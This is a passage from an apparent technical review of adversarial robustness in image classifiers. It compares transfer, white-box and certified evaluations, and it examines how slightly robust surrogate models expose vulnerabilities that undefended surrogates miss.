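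Djilani and colleagues suggest that the undefended half of the ensemble is responsible. The attacks all use undefended surrogates, so their perturbations exploit weaknesses that this half shares. When the researchers later used a robust surrogate, most attacks succeeded less often on the ensemble than on Swin-L, which fits this explanation. They did not test the two halves separately, which would have given more direct evidence.

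The effect depends on the budget. In Djilani and colleagues' results, the comparison between the ensemble and the ResNets is mixed at 8/255, but at 16/255 all seven attacks succeed less often on the ensemble than on any of the three ResNets. MI-FGSM, for example, succeeds 6.23% of the time on the ensemble and 10.02% to 12.40% on the ResNets. The paper states that the trends between defences persist at both budgets, but these results don't support that for the ensemble. At every budget, though, these attacks still succeed more often on the ensemble than on Swin-L.

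This is consistent with the AutoAttack result, because even BASES succeeds on far fewer images than AutoAttack. It also shows how much a transfer rate can depend on the choice of surrogate. AutoAttack breaks the ensemble and Swin-L about equally often, but BASES finds about 19% as many adversarial examples as AutoAttack on the ensemble and only 5% as many on Swin-L.

### White-box attacks at 16/255

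The low targeted rates of TTP and M3D come from attacks at 16/255 on models trained with much smaller perturbation budgets. Results at 4/255 don't establish whether those low rates reflect genuine robustness or weak transfer, because a model can withstand many attacks at 4/255 and almost none at 16/255.

Some direct evidence comes from MadryLab's *robustness*, a software library that Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues at MIT released in 2019 together with trained models. They ran untargeted white-box PGD, with 20 and with 100 steps, on three versions of ResNet-50. The table converts their robust accuracies after 100 steps into the share of correctly classified ImageNet images that the attack broke:

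| Attack budget (ℓ∞) | Undefended | Training budget 4/255 | Training budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | over 99.9% | 46.5% | 31.1% |
| 8/255 | over 99.9% | 79.6% | 59.3% |
| 16/255 | over 99.9% | 97.8% | 89.9% |

An attack at 16/255 reduces the accuracy of the model trained with a budget of 4/255 from 62.42% to 1.37%. Even the model trained with a budget of 8/255 keeps only 4.82%. Adversarial training gives some protection beyond the training budget, but almost none against an untargeted attack at four times that budget.

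These are still lower bounds. The MIT researchers stopped at 100 steps because the results barely differed from those at 20, so extra steps would have added little to this version of PGD, but a better attack could still do more. For example, AutoAttack later reduced the robust accuracy of the model trained with a budget of 4/255 from 33.38% to 27.6% at that same budget.

Djilani and colleagues conclude that the robustness of adversarially trained models does not collapse under much larger perturbations. In their tests on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, LGV's success rate was still only about 15% at 16/255, and TREMBA's was 32.67%. But white-box PGD succeeded on 97.8% of images against a comparable ResNet-50 from MadryLab. The model that Djilani and colleagues used is somewhat more robust at 4/255, but that difference is too small to plausibly explain a gap of more than 80 percentage points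 at 16/255. Their low success rates at 16/255 therefore mainly reflect resistance to transfer from undefended surrogates.

The same reasoning applies to the model trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, on which the untargeted transfer attack of Zhu and colleagues reached a 63.16% success rate. A white-box attack at 16/255 breaks 97.8% of images on a model trained at 4/255, so it would probably break nearly every image on this one. This is an extrapolation, because MadryLab's results include no ℓ∞ training budget between zero and 4/255. Still, weak transfer probably explains most of the transfer attack's failures.

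The evidence on targeted attacks is more limited, because the 97.8% figure counts any wrong answer, whether or not it is the attacker's target. MadryLab reports no targeted results in its table and tests its ℓ2-trained ImageNet model only against ℓ2 attacks. RobustBench's ImageNet ranking goes no higher than 4/255. Naseer et al. and Zhao et al. compare only transfer attacks on the four adversarially trained models in their tables.

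The appendix to *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2020) plots targeted white-box results for eight ImageNet models against perturbation size. Six are versions of Inception v3, one is a ResNet-50 with a defence called adversarial logit pairing, and one is a ResNet-152 with layers that remove noise from its internal features. None of the eight is among the robust models that TTP and M3D attacked.

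MadryLab's library already includes a targeted version of PGD, so a researcher with the weights of the ℓ∞ 1 model could easily settle the question by running this attack at 16/255 towards the same ten target classes that TTP used. If it succeeded 90% of the time, weak transfer would explain nearly all of TTP's failures, whereas a 3% success rate would make robustness much more likely, provided that stronger attacks did no better. Without such a test, TTP's 1.24% success rate is compatible with both explanations, even though the model is almost certainly not robust to untargeted attacks at 16/255.

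### Certificates

Only a certificate can establish with certainty that a low attack success rate reflects genuine robustness. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the model's answer on a given image. The share of images without a certificate is an upper bound on the vulnerability rate, and the share on which attacks succeed is a lower bound. A certificate rules out both untargeted and targeted attacks, because an answer that can't change at all can't change to a target class.

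The two bounds can be very close on small problems. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on a classifier of handwritten digits that had been trained to be certifiable at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Its developers had proved that its robust accuracy was at least 93.32%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%. The true robust accuracy therefore lies between these figures, and at most 0.64% of the test images remain undecided.

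Proofs of this kind examine how a perturbation could spread through the network layer by layer, which becomes difficult for large networks. Randomised smoothing avoids the problem by treating the network as a black box and changing how it is used:

1. Make many copies of the image and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy.
2. Classify every noisy copy with the original network.
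3. Answer with the class that occurs most often. This vote is the smoothed classifier.
4. From the counts, calculate a lower bound p_A on the probability of the winning class and an upper bound p_B on that of every other class.

The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every perturbation whose ℓ2 norm is less than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The formula works because a small shift of the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, and the old and new clouds overlap so much that the vote can't change by more than a calculable amount. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.8 and p_B is 0.2, R is about 0.42.

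The same argument gives a stronger guarantee against a single target class. Ruling out "gibbon" only requires p_B to bound the probability of "gibbon", which is usually far below that of the runner-up. If that probability is at most 0.0001, R rises from 0.42 to about 1.14. Within this larger distance, the prediction can't be "gibbon", though it might be another wrong class.

The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, not the original network without the noise, which is the model a transfer study normally attacks. It also holds only at a chosen confidence level, because the probabilities are estimated from a sample. More noise allows a larger R only if the network can still recognise the image. Croce and Hein judged in 2020 that provable defences, including smoothing, could not yet match the measured robustness of adversarial training on data such as CIFAR-10 at large budgets.

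Smoothing cannot plausibly certify the 16/255 budget at which Naseer and colleagues measured their low targeted success rates. That budget allows an ℓ2 norm of up to about 24.3 on a 224 by 224 colour image, so R would have to be at least that large in a certificate based on this formula. If all of 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label, p_A is about 0.99993 at 99.9% confidence, and R is about 3.8σ. For R to reach 24.3, σ would have to be about 6.4, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and little of the photograph would remain recognisable. Even 4/255 would require a σ of about 1.6. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 requires a σ of only about 0.13, so smoothing can plausibly certify budgets as small as the ℓ2 training budgets in TTP's table.

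## Targeted attacks made on slightly robust surrogates

Changing only the surrogate, while keeping the target model, attack and budget fixed, can also reveal weak transfer without a white-box attack. Any rise in the success rate must then come from the surrogate, not the target model. Springer and colleagues ran this experiment in 2021 with targeted attacks on ImageNet, using both ordinary and adversarially trained target models.

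### Ten versions of one surrogate

The surrogates were ten versions of ResNet-50, one ordinary and nine adversarially trained with ℓ2 budgets from 0.01 to 5. Springer and colleagues call a network "slightly robust" if its training budget was small, such as 0.1.

They drew 1,000 images from the ImageNet validation set, no two from the same class, and assigned the target classes at random so that each class was the target for exactly one image. The results therefore don't depend on a handful of target classes, as TTP's do. For each surrogate they made one adversarial example per image, in 300 steps:

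1. Randomly resize and crop the current image, and mirror it half the time, so that the perturbation doesn't rely on exact pixel positions.
2. Compute the gradient of the target class's logit on the surrogate.
3. Blur the gradient slightly, which also makes it less sensitive to position.
4. Add nine tenths of the direction accumulated over earlier steps.
5. Move every pixel value a small step in the resulting direction, and bring it back within the budget if necessary.

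Unlike cross-entropy, this logit loss keeps a useful gradient when the surrogate is already confident.

### Results on ordinary target models

The table gives targeted success rates at 16/255 for six of the ten ordinary target models that Springer and colleagues tabulate. CLIP is a transformer trained to match images with short descriptions instead of sorting them into ImageNet classes.

| Target model | Ordinary surrogate | Surrogate trained at ℓ2 0.1 | Surrogate trained at ℓ2 1 |
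|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ResNet50V2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| NASNetLarge | 60.3% | 81.6% | 58.3% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

On CLIP, successes rose from 4 images in 1,000 to 267. Changing the surrogate also helped more than improving the loss. The attack did better on all ten target models with plain cross-entropy and the surrogate trained at 0.1 than with the logit loss and an ordinary surrogate.

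None of these target models has a defence, so nobody would have taken the 0.4% as a sign of robustness. The results help check the method by showing that changing the surrogate can expose weak transfer where it is known to exist. They also show that the method can miss much of a model's vulnerability. The best surrogate in the table reached 36.0% on ViT, but in Liang and colleagues' experiments an attack made on ViT itself succeeded for 96.0% of images.

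With the logit loss, attack success on every convolutional target model peaked at a surrogate training budget of about 0.1 and then fell. The transformers were easiest to attack from somewhat more robust surrogates. The best training budget also depends on the loss. With cross-entropy, success on VGG16 rose from 59.4% at a budget of 0.1 to 69.3% at a budget of 1.

### Results on adversarially trained target models

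Springer and colleagues then attacked five networks adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3: DenseNet-161, VGG16, MobileNetV2, ResNeXt-50 and ShuffleNetV2. A perturbation at 16/255 can have an ℓ2 norm about eight times that budget. Yet they report that examples made on the ordinary ResNet-50 "do not transfer" to these models. The targeted success rate rose substantially as the surrogate became more robust. They plot the rates but don't tabulate them, so the size of the increase is less clear than its direction.

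Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison on CIFAR-10 in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, using ResNet-18 surrogates to attack two VGG16 models adversarially trained with ℓ2 budgets of 0.01 and 0.05. On the model trained at 0.01, targeted success rose from 20.18% with an ordinary surrogate to 43.01% with a surrogate trained the same way as the target. On the model trained at 0.05, it rose from 4.83% to 35.54%.

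Using only the ordinary surrogate would have made the second model look far more robust than the first. Matched surrogates shrink the difference from a factor of about four to 1.2, so most of the apparent advantage of the larger training budget came from poorer transfer.

### The inference from a fixed target model

As in the comparison of GAP and M3D on the SIN model, the difference between the two success rates is a lower bound on what the weaker attack missed:

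$$\text{share of images where the first attack missed one} \;\ge\; T_{\text{robust}} - T_{\text{ordinary}},$$

where the two terms on the right are the transfer success rates with the robust and the ordinary surrogate. For the VGG16 trained at 0.05, the difference is 30.71 percentage points. The ordinary surrogate failed on 95.17% of the images, so weak transfer explains at least 32% of its failures on that model.

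Even if the rate had stayed low with the robust surrogate, a different surrogate or a direct attack might have succeeded. But a low rate with robust surrogates would be better evidence of robustness than the repeated failures of GAP, TTP and M3D, which all used ordinary surrogates.

Weak transfer was also at least partly responsible for the low success rate with an ordinary surrogate on the five ImageNet models. Their ℓ2 training budget was six times the larger of the two in TTP's table, yet attacks made on more robust surrogates produced successful perturbations where those made on the ordinary one had failed. Weak transfer could well be part of the reason TTP's ensemble reached only 1.24% on the model trained at ℓ∞ 1, too. Nobody seems to have published a test of slightly robust surrogates on that model, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

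### Transfer of internal features

To find out why slightly robust surrogates work better, Springer and colleagues tested whether an attack on one network's internal features also changes those of another. They used the penultimate layer, whose outputs the network combines into its class scores. The experiment had four steps:

1. Choose 10 images as feature targets and 990 others as starting images, all from different classes.
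2. For each of the 9,900 pairs, alter the starting image by at most 16/255 so that the surrogate's penultimate-layer outputs come as close as possible to those for the feature target.
3. Feed the altered image and the feature target to another network.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between that network's penultimate-layer outputs for the two images.

If the surrogate and the other network respond to the same patterns, two images that look alike to one should also look alike to the other. The average similarities for four ordinary networks were:

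| Other network | Ordinary surrogate | Trained at 0.1 | Trained at 0.5 | Trained at 1 | Trained at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.333 | 0.528 | 0.520 | 0.486 | 0.333 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.672 | 0.726 | 0.706 | 0.679 | 0.584 |
| ViT | 0.066 | 0.195 | 0.206 | 0.203 | 0.086 |
| CLIP | 0.529 | 0.585 | 0.606 | 0.613 | 0.566 |

The figures can only be compared within a row. CLIP scores 0.529 with the ordinary surrogate even though targeted attacks from that surrogate almost never succeed on it, so CLIP probably gives fairly similar outputs for any two photographs. Within each row, similarity rises and then falls, peaking at roughly the same training budgets as targeted success.

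Springer and colleagues conclude that a slightly robust network shares features with every ordinary network they tested, while two ordinary networks may share few. They attribute the decline at larger training budgets to features that very robust networks ignore.

This would also explain why more robust surrogates do better against robust target models, which presumably ignore the same features. But the experiment only measured feature transfer to ordinary networks, so it provides no direct evidence that the explanation holds for robust targets.

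### Smoothness and gradient similarity

Zhang and colleagues explain the peak as a trade-off between two properties of the surrogate. One is the cosine similarity between its gradient and the target model's. The other is smoothness, or how little the surrogate's gradient changes as the image changes. They measure smoothness by the largest curvature of the loss, σ, so a smaller σ means a smoother model.

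Adversarial training reduces this curvature. At an image where the loss is already at a local minimum, the gradient is zero, and the worst perturbation within a small ℓ2 budget ε raises the loss by about

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta)-L(x)\;\approx\;\tfrac12\,\sigma\,\varepsilon^2.$$

Training against that perturbation therefore penalises σ. In their measurements, smoothness improved steeply at small training budgets and then levelled off, while gradient similarity to ordinary models declined gradually. A small budget thus makes a model much smoother with little loss of similarity, but beyond a certain point, increasing the budget only reduces similarity further.

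They also derive a lower bound on the probability of transfer, which has the form

$$C-k\sqrt{1-S},$$

where S is the lowest gradient similarity over the data and C is larger for a smoother surrogate. The bound indicates which way each property pushes, but it says little about actual success rates. Under the conditions they assume, k is close to √2. The average similarity they measured between an ordinary ResNet-18 and an ordinary VGG16 was 0.141. Even if S were that high, C would have to exceed 1.3 for the bound to rise above zero.

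In the measurements, smoothness and similarity together accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in attack success between surrogates for a given target model and attack budget. Smoothness mattered more at larger budgets, which fits the idea that the gradient then has to stay valid over a longer distance.

In targeted attacks on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the benefit of a slightly robust surrogate depended on the attack budget. Replacing an ordinary ResNet-50 surrogate with a lightly adversarially trained one raised the success rate against an ordinary VGG16 from 33.6% to 84.7% at 16/255, but left it at 2.1% at 4/255. A comparison at 4/255 alone would have suggested that the choice of surrogate made no difference.

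Zhang and colleagues explain the loss of similarity differently from Springer and colleagues. They argue that adversarial training adds images unlike natural ones, so the surrogate learns a different distribution from an ordinary target model. The two explanations are compatible, since a model trained on a different distribution may well rely on different features.

Adversarially training the surrogate can make it more similar to a robust target model. Replacing an ordinary surrogate with an adversarially trained one raised similarity to an adversarially trained VGG16 from 0.131 to 0.178, but barely changed similarity to an ordinary VGG16, which went from 0.141 to 0.139.

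A surrogate can also gain both smoothness and similarity without adversarial training. The method Zhang and colleagues call SAM&JR penalises steep changes in the logits and favours weights that can vary slightly without raising the loss. It raised similarity to the adversarially trained VGG16 to 0.224, more than adversarial training did. Against the CIFAR-10 model trained at 0.01, attacks made on the resulting surrogate succeeded 58.81% of the time, compared with 43.01% for the matched surrogate. Against the model trained at 0.05, they succeeded only 15.11% of the time, compared with 35.54%. Matching the target model's training therefore mattered more for the more robust model.

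### One surrogate architecture

Springer and colleagues used only ResNet-50 as a surrogate, because training robust ImageNet models is expensive. They took all the robust ImageNet networks, surrogates and targets alike, from the same public release, so shared training methods may have helped the attacks transfer. Both limitations make it less certain that a robust surrogate would help as much in other settings. They don't weaken the inference about the models tested, since any successful adversarial example shows that a model is vulnerable.

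Other studies suggest that the effect extends beyond this setup. *Defense That Attacks* reports better transfer from adversarially trained surrogates across 36 architectures. Byun, Kwon and colleagues (2023) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 surrogate with one robustly trained at ℓ2 0.1, using seven targeted attacks on five ordinary transformers (*Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples*). The robust surrogate did better in all 35 comparisons. With their own attack, CFM, success on ViT rose from 4.3% to 29.5%.

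Zhang and colleagues found the same rise and fall on commercial image-recognition services. At 16/255, targeted attacks on Alibaba Cloud succeeded 6.4% of the time with an ordinary surrogate, 13.8% with one trained with a budget of 1, and 5.0% with one trained with a budget of 5.

A more recent partial replication had mixed results. In *Everywhere Attack*, Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025) used a ResNet-50 surrogate trained at an ℓ2 budget of only 0.01. With the logit loss, this surrogate raised average success on four ordinary target models from 38.6% to 46.0%. But success on VGG16 fell from 61.9% to 55.9%, and it fell with five of the six attacks they tested without adding their own method. The very small training budget might explain a weak gain, but not a loss. They also used a different version of VGG16, different images and fewer steps than Springer and colleagues did. They tested no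 adversarially trained target models, and no other study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated that part of Springer and colleagues' experiment with targeted attacks.

### The missing white-box ceiling

Springer and colleagues did not run a targeted white-box attack on their robust target models, so it is unclear how many successful perturbations their transfer attacks missed, even with the best surrogate.

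Byun and colleagues provide such a ceiling for a much less robust model. They also used their ResNet-50 trained at ℓ2 0.1 as a target model, attacking it at 16/255 both from an ordinary ResNet-50 and directly. Four of their seven attacks show the range:

| Attack | Transfer from the ordinary ResNet-50 | White-box | Normalised transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DI | 10.9% | 98.9% | 11% |
| RDI | 34.8% | 98.8% | 35% |
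| Admix-RDI | 52.4% | 98.9% | 53% |
| CFM-RDI | 75.5% | 98.3% | 77% |

DI randomly enlarges and pads the image at each step, and RDI then shrinks it back to its original size. Admix also blends in other images, while CFM mixes features of unaltered images into the surrogate's inner layers.

With DI, the transferred examples failed on 89.1% of images, although a successful targeted perturbation existed for at least 88.0%. Weak transfer explains almost all of these failures, even though the surrogate and the target model share an architecture. The earlier tests of TTP included a ResNet-50 with the same training budget. TTP's success rate on it was 45.40% with one surrogate and 74.95% with four. If that model is about as vulnerable as the one Byun and colleagues attacked, weak transfer also explains nearly all of TTP's failures on it.

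The highest achievable attack success rate could be much lower for models trained with larger budgets. An ℓ2 budget of 3 is 30 times the one in this test, and a model trained at that budget may resist many targeted perturbations at 16/255 no matter which surrogate the attacker uses.

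## Comparisons of defended and undefended surrogates across many models

Four later studies compare defended and undefended surrogates on a wider range of models than Springer and colleagues did. Three also give white-box results for the same target models, so readers can see how much of the known vulnerability each surrogate reveals. All the attacks on robust classifiers are untargeted, so the results show how much the choice of surrogate can hide a robust model's weaknesses, but not how often a better surrogate would make the model predict a chosen class.

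### Robust surrogates at 4/255

In their third experiment, Djilani and colleagues ran nine transfer attacks from each of two WideResNet-101-2 surrogates, one undefended and one adversarially trained. One of the attacks, GHOST, randomly rescales the surrogate's skip connections (shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it), so that each step of the attack uses a slightly different network.

They also ran BASES and TREMBA, which query the target model, with ordinary and robust sets of surrogates. The ordinary set for BASES had ten networks, while the robust set consisted of the robust WideResNet-101-2 and a robust Swin-B. The table gives the success rates of GHOST and BASES, with AutoAttack's direct success rates for comparison:

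| Target model | AutoAttack | GHOST, ordinary surrogate | GHOST, robust surrogate | BASES, ordinary surrogates | BASES, robust surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 50.53% | 1.13% | 14.15% | 2.36% | 11.95% |
| ConvNeXt-L, adversarially trained | 25.95% | 0.48% | 9.23% | 1.16% | 12.02% |
| Mixed ensemble | 25.48% | 1.70% | 6.69% | 4.77% | 11.77% |
| Swin-L, adversarially trained | 25.98% | 0.53% | 8.16% | 1.26% | 12.55% |
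| ResNet-50, undefended | | 49.36% | 17.95% | 81.08% | 17.94% |

On Swin-L, the robust surrogate raised GHOST's success rate from 0.53% to 8.16%, and its normalised transfer rate from 2% to 31%. BASES's success rate rose from 5% to 48% of AutoAttack's, but that gain is harder to attribute to robustness because its surrogates also changed in number and architecture. The new surrogates included Swin-B, a smaller model of the same design as Swin-L, trained by the same developers.

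With the robust surrogate, even a simple transfer attack did as well on Swin-L as a query attack. MI-FGSM succeeded on 8.94% of images without querying Swin-L, while Square Attack succeeded on 8.65% with up to 1,000 queries per image.

Averaged over the 11 attacks and four robust target models, the gain was about 6.5 percentage points. Djilani and colleagues doubt that robust surrogates are a suitable answer to strong defences, since the best attack on Swin-L, BASES, succeeded only 12.55% of the time. But AutoAttack breaks only 25.98% of images on that model, so BASES reached almost half of the highest known success rate.

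LGV started from the same robust network as GHOST but gained only 0.47 points on Swin-L, ending at 1.57%. Djilani and colleagues suspected that LGV's extra training of the surrogate had destroyed its robustness, so they ran AutoAttack on ten networks from each method. The GHOST networks kept 51.54% accuracy on average, and the LGV networks kept none. Evidently, the surrogate had to remain robust during the attack, not just start from robust weights.

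### The same comparison on 181 models

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested nine attacks with 181 models, using 18 as surrogates and 163 as targets. The defended models, all from RobustBench, included 66 targets for CIFAR-10 and 17 for ImageNet. The attacks used RobustBench's budgets of 8/255 and 4/255.

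For each dataset, they ranked the defended models by accuracy under white-box AutoAttack and picked the least robust, the median and the most robust as surrogates. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the defended target models lost, first averaged over all nine attacks and then for VNI-FGSM alone:

| Surrogate | CIFAR-10, all attacks | CIFAR-10, VNI-FGSM | ImageNet, all attacks | ImageNet, VNI-FGSM |
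|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 2.54 | 3.40 | 1.70 | 1.67 |
| Least robust defended | 7.15 | 10.33 | 3.41 | 6.01 |
| Median defended | 9.00 | 17.19 | 4.22 | 8.07 |
| Most robust defended | 8.27 | 15.56 | 4.38 | 7.71 |

Fenaux and colleagues summarise the advantage of defended surrogates as 4.61 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.71 on ImageNet. Both figures are for the least robust of the three defended surrogates. With the median surrogate, the advantage is 6.46 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.52 on ImageNet.

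These gains are smaller than the 6.5 points in the WideResNet experiment mostly because of how Fenaux and colleagues calculate them. They average over nine attacks, and two of these, BIA and SSAH, reduce defended models' accuracy by less than 2.5 points with any surrogate, which lowers the mean. They also divide by all images, including those a model gets wrong without an attack.

VNI-FGSM allows a fairer comparison because both studies used it on ImageNet at 4/255. Replacing undefended surrogates with the median defended one lowered the target models' accuracy by another 6.40 percentage points. The targets classify 71.66% of unaltered images correctly, so the drop is about 8.9% of the correctly classified images. The corresponding gain for Djilani and colleagues, averaged over their four robust targets, is 8.2 percentage points.

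An attacker would use whichever attack works best with the available surrogates. On CIFAR-10, the best attack with undefended surrogates is OPS, against which defended models lose 4.61 points (by coincidence the same number as the average gain). The best with a defended surrogate is VNI-FGSM, against which they lose 17.19 points. Fenaux and colleagues conclude from this comparison that benchmarks with only undefended surrogates have understated the damage by a factor of up to 3.73. On ImageNet, the same comparison gives a factor of about 2.2.

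They also treat the choice of surrogate as a game in which the attacker doesn't know whether the defender has chosen to deploy a defended model. On ImageNet, the attacker's best strategy is to use VNI-FGSM with a defended surrogate 95.82% of the time and OPS with an undefended one otherwise. Keeping the decision secret raises the defender's accuracy by only 0.18 points. An evaluation that uses only undefended surrogates therefore tests a poor strategy, even for an attacker who knows nothing about the target model's training.

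### Same architecture, different training

Wang and colleagues tested whether a shared architecture is enough for attacks to transfer between an ordinary model and an adversarially trained one, a setting they call robustness-mismatch transfer. As reported earlier, attacks from an ordinary ResNet-50 succeeded on at most 2.2% of images against an adversarially trained ResNet-50 at 4/255. Attacks from the adversarially trained model also transferred poorly. The seven attacks tested succeeded on 1.4% to 6.4% of images against the ordinary model, compared with 94% to 100% for white-box attacks.

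Plain PGD gives the clearest comparison, because the study also includes three other robust surrogates for the same target model:

| Surrogate for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 | PGD success at 4/255 |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 0.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B, robust | 6.8% |
| Swin-B, robust | 7.0% |
| ViT-B, robust | 7.4% |
| The target model itself (white-box) | 32.2% |

Attacks made with the ordinary surrogate succeeded on 2 of 500 images, while those made with each of the three robust surrogates succeeded on 34 to 37, even though two of the three are transformers and the target is a convolutional network. The normalised transfer rate is about 1% with the ordinary surrogate, which would make the target look almost invulnerable to transfer, and 21% to 23% with the robust surrogates.

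### Robust surrogates at 16/255

The largest gains come from *Defense That Attacks*, in which Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa adversarially trained 36 architectures and compared them with ordinary versions. To test transfer, they used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, with both versions of each. They attacked 2,000 ImageNet photographs with perturbations of up to 16/255, using MIG, which follows gradients averaged along a path from a black image to the photograph.

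The eight adversarially trained target models classify an average of 64.3% of the unaltered photographs correctly, and the ordinary ones 78.3%. The last column of the table gives the fall in accuracy as a share of that starting point:

| Surrogate | Target model | Accuracy under attack | Correctly classified images broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Adversarially trained | 48.09% | about 25% |
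| Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained | 13.16% | about 80% |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 32.88% | about 58% |
| Adversarially trained | Ordinary | 26.58% | about 66% |

Replacing undefended surrogates with defended ones raised the attack success rate against the robust models by about 54 percentage points. The target models, images and attack budget stayed the same, so weak transfer explains roughly 70% of the failed attacks from undefended surrogates.

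White-box results suggest that the true share is higher. When Awad and colleagues ran PGD on the eight target models at 5/255, the largest budget they tested, average accuracy fell to 10.1%, so the attack broke about 85% of the images the models had classified correctly. A budget of 16/255 permits all the same perturbations, so the white-box success rate there must be at least as high. The normalised transfer rate is therefore between 25% and 30% for the ordinary surrogates and between 80% and 94% for the adversarially trained ones.

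The models aren't especially robust, since their training budget was only 2/255. Awad and colleagues also trained every surrogate and target model with the same algorithm and budget, so the models resemble each other more than an attacker could usually expect, and the gain may partly reflect that similarity.

Architecture also affected the results, but less than whether the surrogate was adversarially trained. With adversarially trained convolutional networks as surrogates, the convolutional targets kept 9.0% accuracy and the one transformer target kept 19.3%. With an adversarially trained transformer as the surrogate, the convolutional targets kept 23.8% and the transformer kept 6.9%. Even the highest of these accuracies is far below the 48.09% that the robust models kept against ordinary surrogates.

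### How much the white-box ceiling explains

A gain of 54 percentage points at 16/255 seems hard to reconcile with gains of 5 to 13 points for GHOST at 4/255. One possible explanation is that fewer successful perturbations exist at the smaller budget, so even attacks crafted on an ideal surrogate would succeed less often. If this fully explained the difference, the normalised transfer rate would be about the same at both budgets.

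Wang and colleagues provide the data to test this. They ran PGD between four robust classifiers at both budgets and also attacked each classifier directly. In the table, each transfer rate is the average over the other three models as surrogates:

| Robust target model | White-box, 4/255 | Transfer, 4/255 | Normalised, 4/255 | White-box, 16/255 | Transfer, 16/255 | Normalised, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
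| ResNet-50 | 32.2% | 7.1% | 22% | 88.2% | 37.6% | 43% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 14.2% | 1.7% | 12% | 63.0% | 18.7% | 30% |
| ViT-B | 42.0% | 9.8% | 23% | 95.2% | 47.6% | 50% |
| Swin-B | 32.4% | 4.7% | 14% | 92.4% | 44.7% | 48% |
| Average | 30.2% | 5.8% | 18% | 84.7% | 37.2% | 43% |

The ceiling rises from 30.2% to 84.7%. If the normalised rates had stayed at their 4/255 level, the average transfer rate at 16/255 would have been about 16% instead of 37.2%. The higher ceiling therefore accounts for about 10 of the 31 percentage points by which transfer improved.

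The rest of the rise in the normalised rate can occur even if the models share no more weaknesses at the larger budget. In the first-order account, a transferred perturbation achieves a fraction A of the white-box gain, so it needs 1/A times the budget to have the same effect. If A is 0.25, a transferred example needs a budget of 16/255 to break an image that a white-box attack breaks at 4/255. Raising the budget from 4/255 to 16/255 therefore adds that image to the transfer attack's successes but not to the white-box attack's, and the normalised rate rises even though A hasn't changed.

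The measured rates fit this account fairly well. On each of the four models, transfer at 16/255 succeeds slightly more often than a white-box attack at 4/255, so an attacker using another robust model as the surrogate needs a little less than four times the perturbation budget to match the white-box attack.

In a similar calculation for the models of Awad and colleagues, attacks from adversarially trained surrogates at 16/255 succeeded about as often as a white-box attack between 4/255 and 5/255. Attacks from ordinary surrogates at 16/255 succeeded only slightly more often than a white-box attack at 1/255, which succeeded on about 22% of correctly classified images. By this measure, an ordinary surrogate wastes more than nine tenths of its perturbation budget on a robust model. These factors are approximate because the comparisons use averages and, in the second case, also different attacks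 and image sets.

The denominators are also uncertain, because Wang and colleagues ran PGD for only ten steps. Their attack succeeded on 32.2% of images at 4/255, whereas AutoAttack succeeded on 43.84% in another study of what appears to be the same ResNet-50. Using the higher figure as the denominator would lower the model's normalised rate at 4/255 from 22% to 16%, though the two studies used different images.

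Even a very good surrogate would probably leave many failures at 4/255, since AutoAttack itself fails on 74% of images on Swin-L.

### Robust surrogates against ordinary models

At 4/255, robust surrogates strengthen attacks on robust models but weaken them on undefended ones, so a general improvement in attack strength can't explain their effect. In the first table of this section, the robust surrogate raised GHOST's success on every robust target model but reduced it on the undefended ResNet-50 from 49.36% to 17.95%. Fenaux and colleagues found the same reversal on a larger scale. Attacks from undefended surrogates reduced the accuracy of undefended ImageNet models by 25.05 points more than attacks from the best defended surrogate did, and on CIFAR-10 the difference was 49.20 points.

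LGV again worked nearly as well from the robust surrogate as from the ordinary one. Against the undefended ResNet-50, it succeeded on 81.34% of images with the robust surrogate and 87.39% with the ordinary one.

The reversal disappears at 16/255. In Awad and colleagues' tests, attacks from adversarially trained surrogates fooled even ordinary models on 66% of correctly classified images, compared with 58% for attacks from ordinary surrogates. Wang and colleagues report that PGD on a robust Swin-B made four ordinary classifiers err on 78.5% of images on average. PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50, one of the four, averaged 6.2% on the other three.

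The larger attack budget is probably the main reason. A robust surrogate forces the attack to alter features that small perturbations barely affect, and 4/255 may be too small a budget for that. At 16/255 the attack can change these features substantially, and ordinary models also use many of them. The surrogate's training budget may contribute too, because Jiang and Chen found that at 16/255, attacks from surrogates trained with small budgets succeeded far more often against an ordinary Swin-B than attacks from those trained with large ones.

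The gain on ordinary models at 16/255 means that part of the improvement on robust models could come from a generally stronger attack. But the gain was about 8 percentage points on ordinary models and 54 on robust ones, so most of the improvement on robust models is specific to them.

### What robust models have in common

Wang and colleagues use sensitivity maps to compare where different models are vulnerable. To make a map, they compute the gradient of the loss for an unaltered image, then set each entry to 0 if its absolute value is at most 0.00001, and otherwise to +1 or −1 according to its sign. They then compute the cosine similarity between two models' maps and average it over 100 images.

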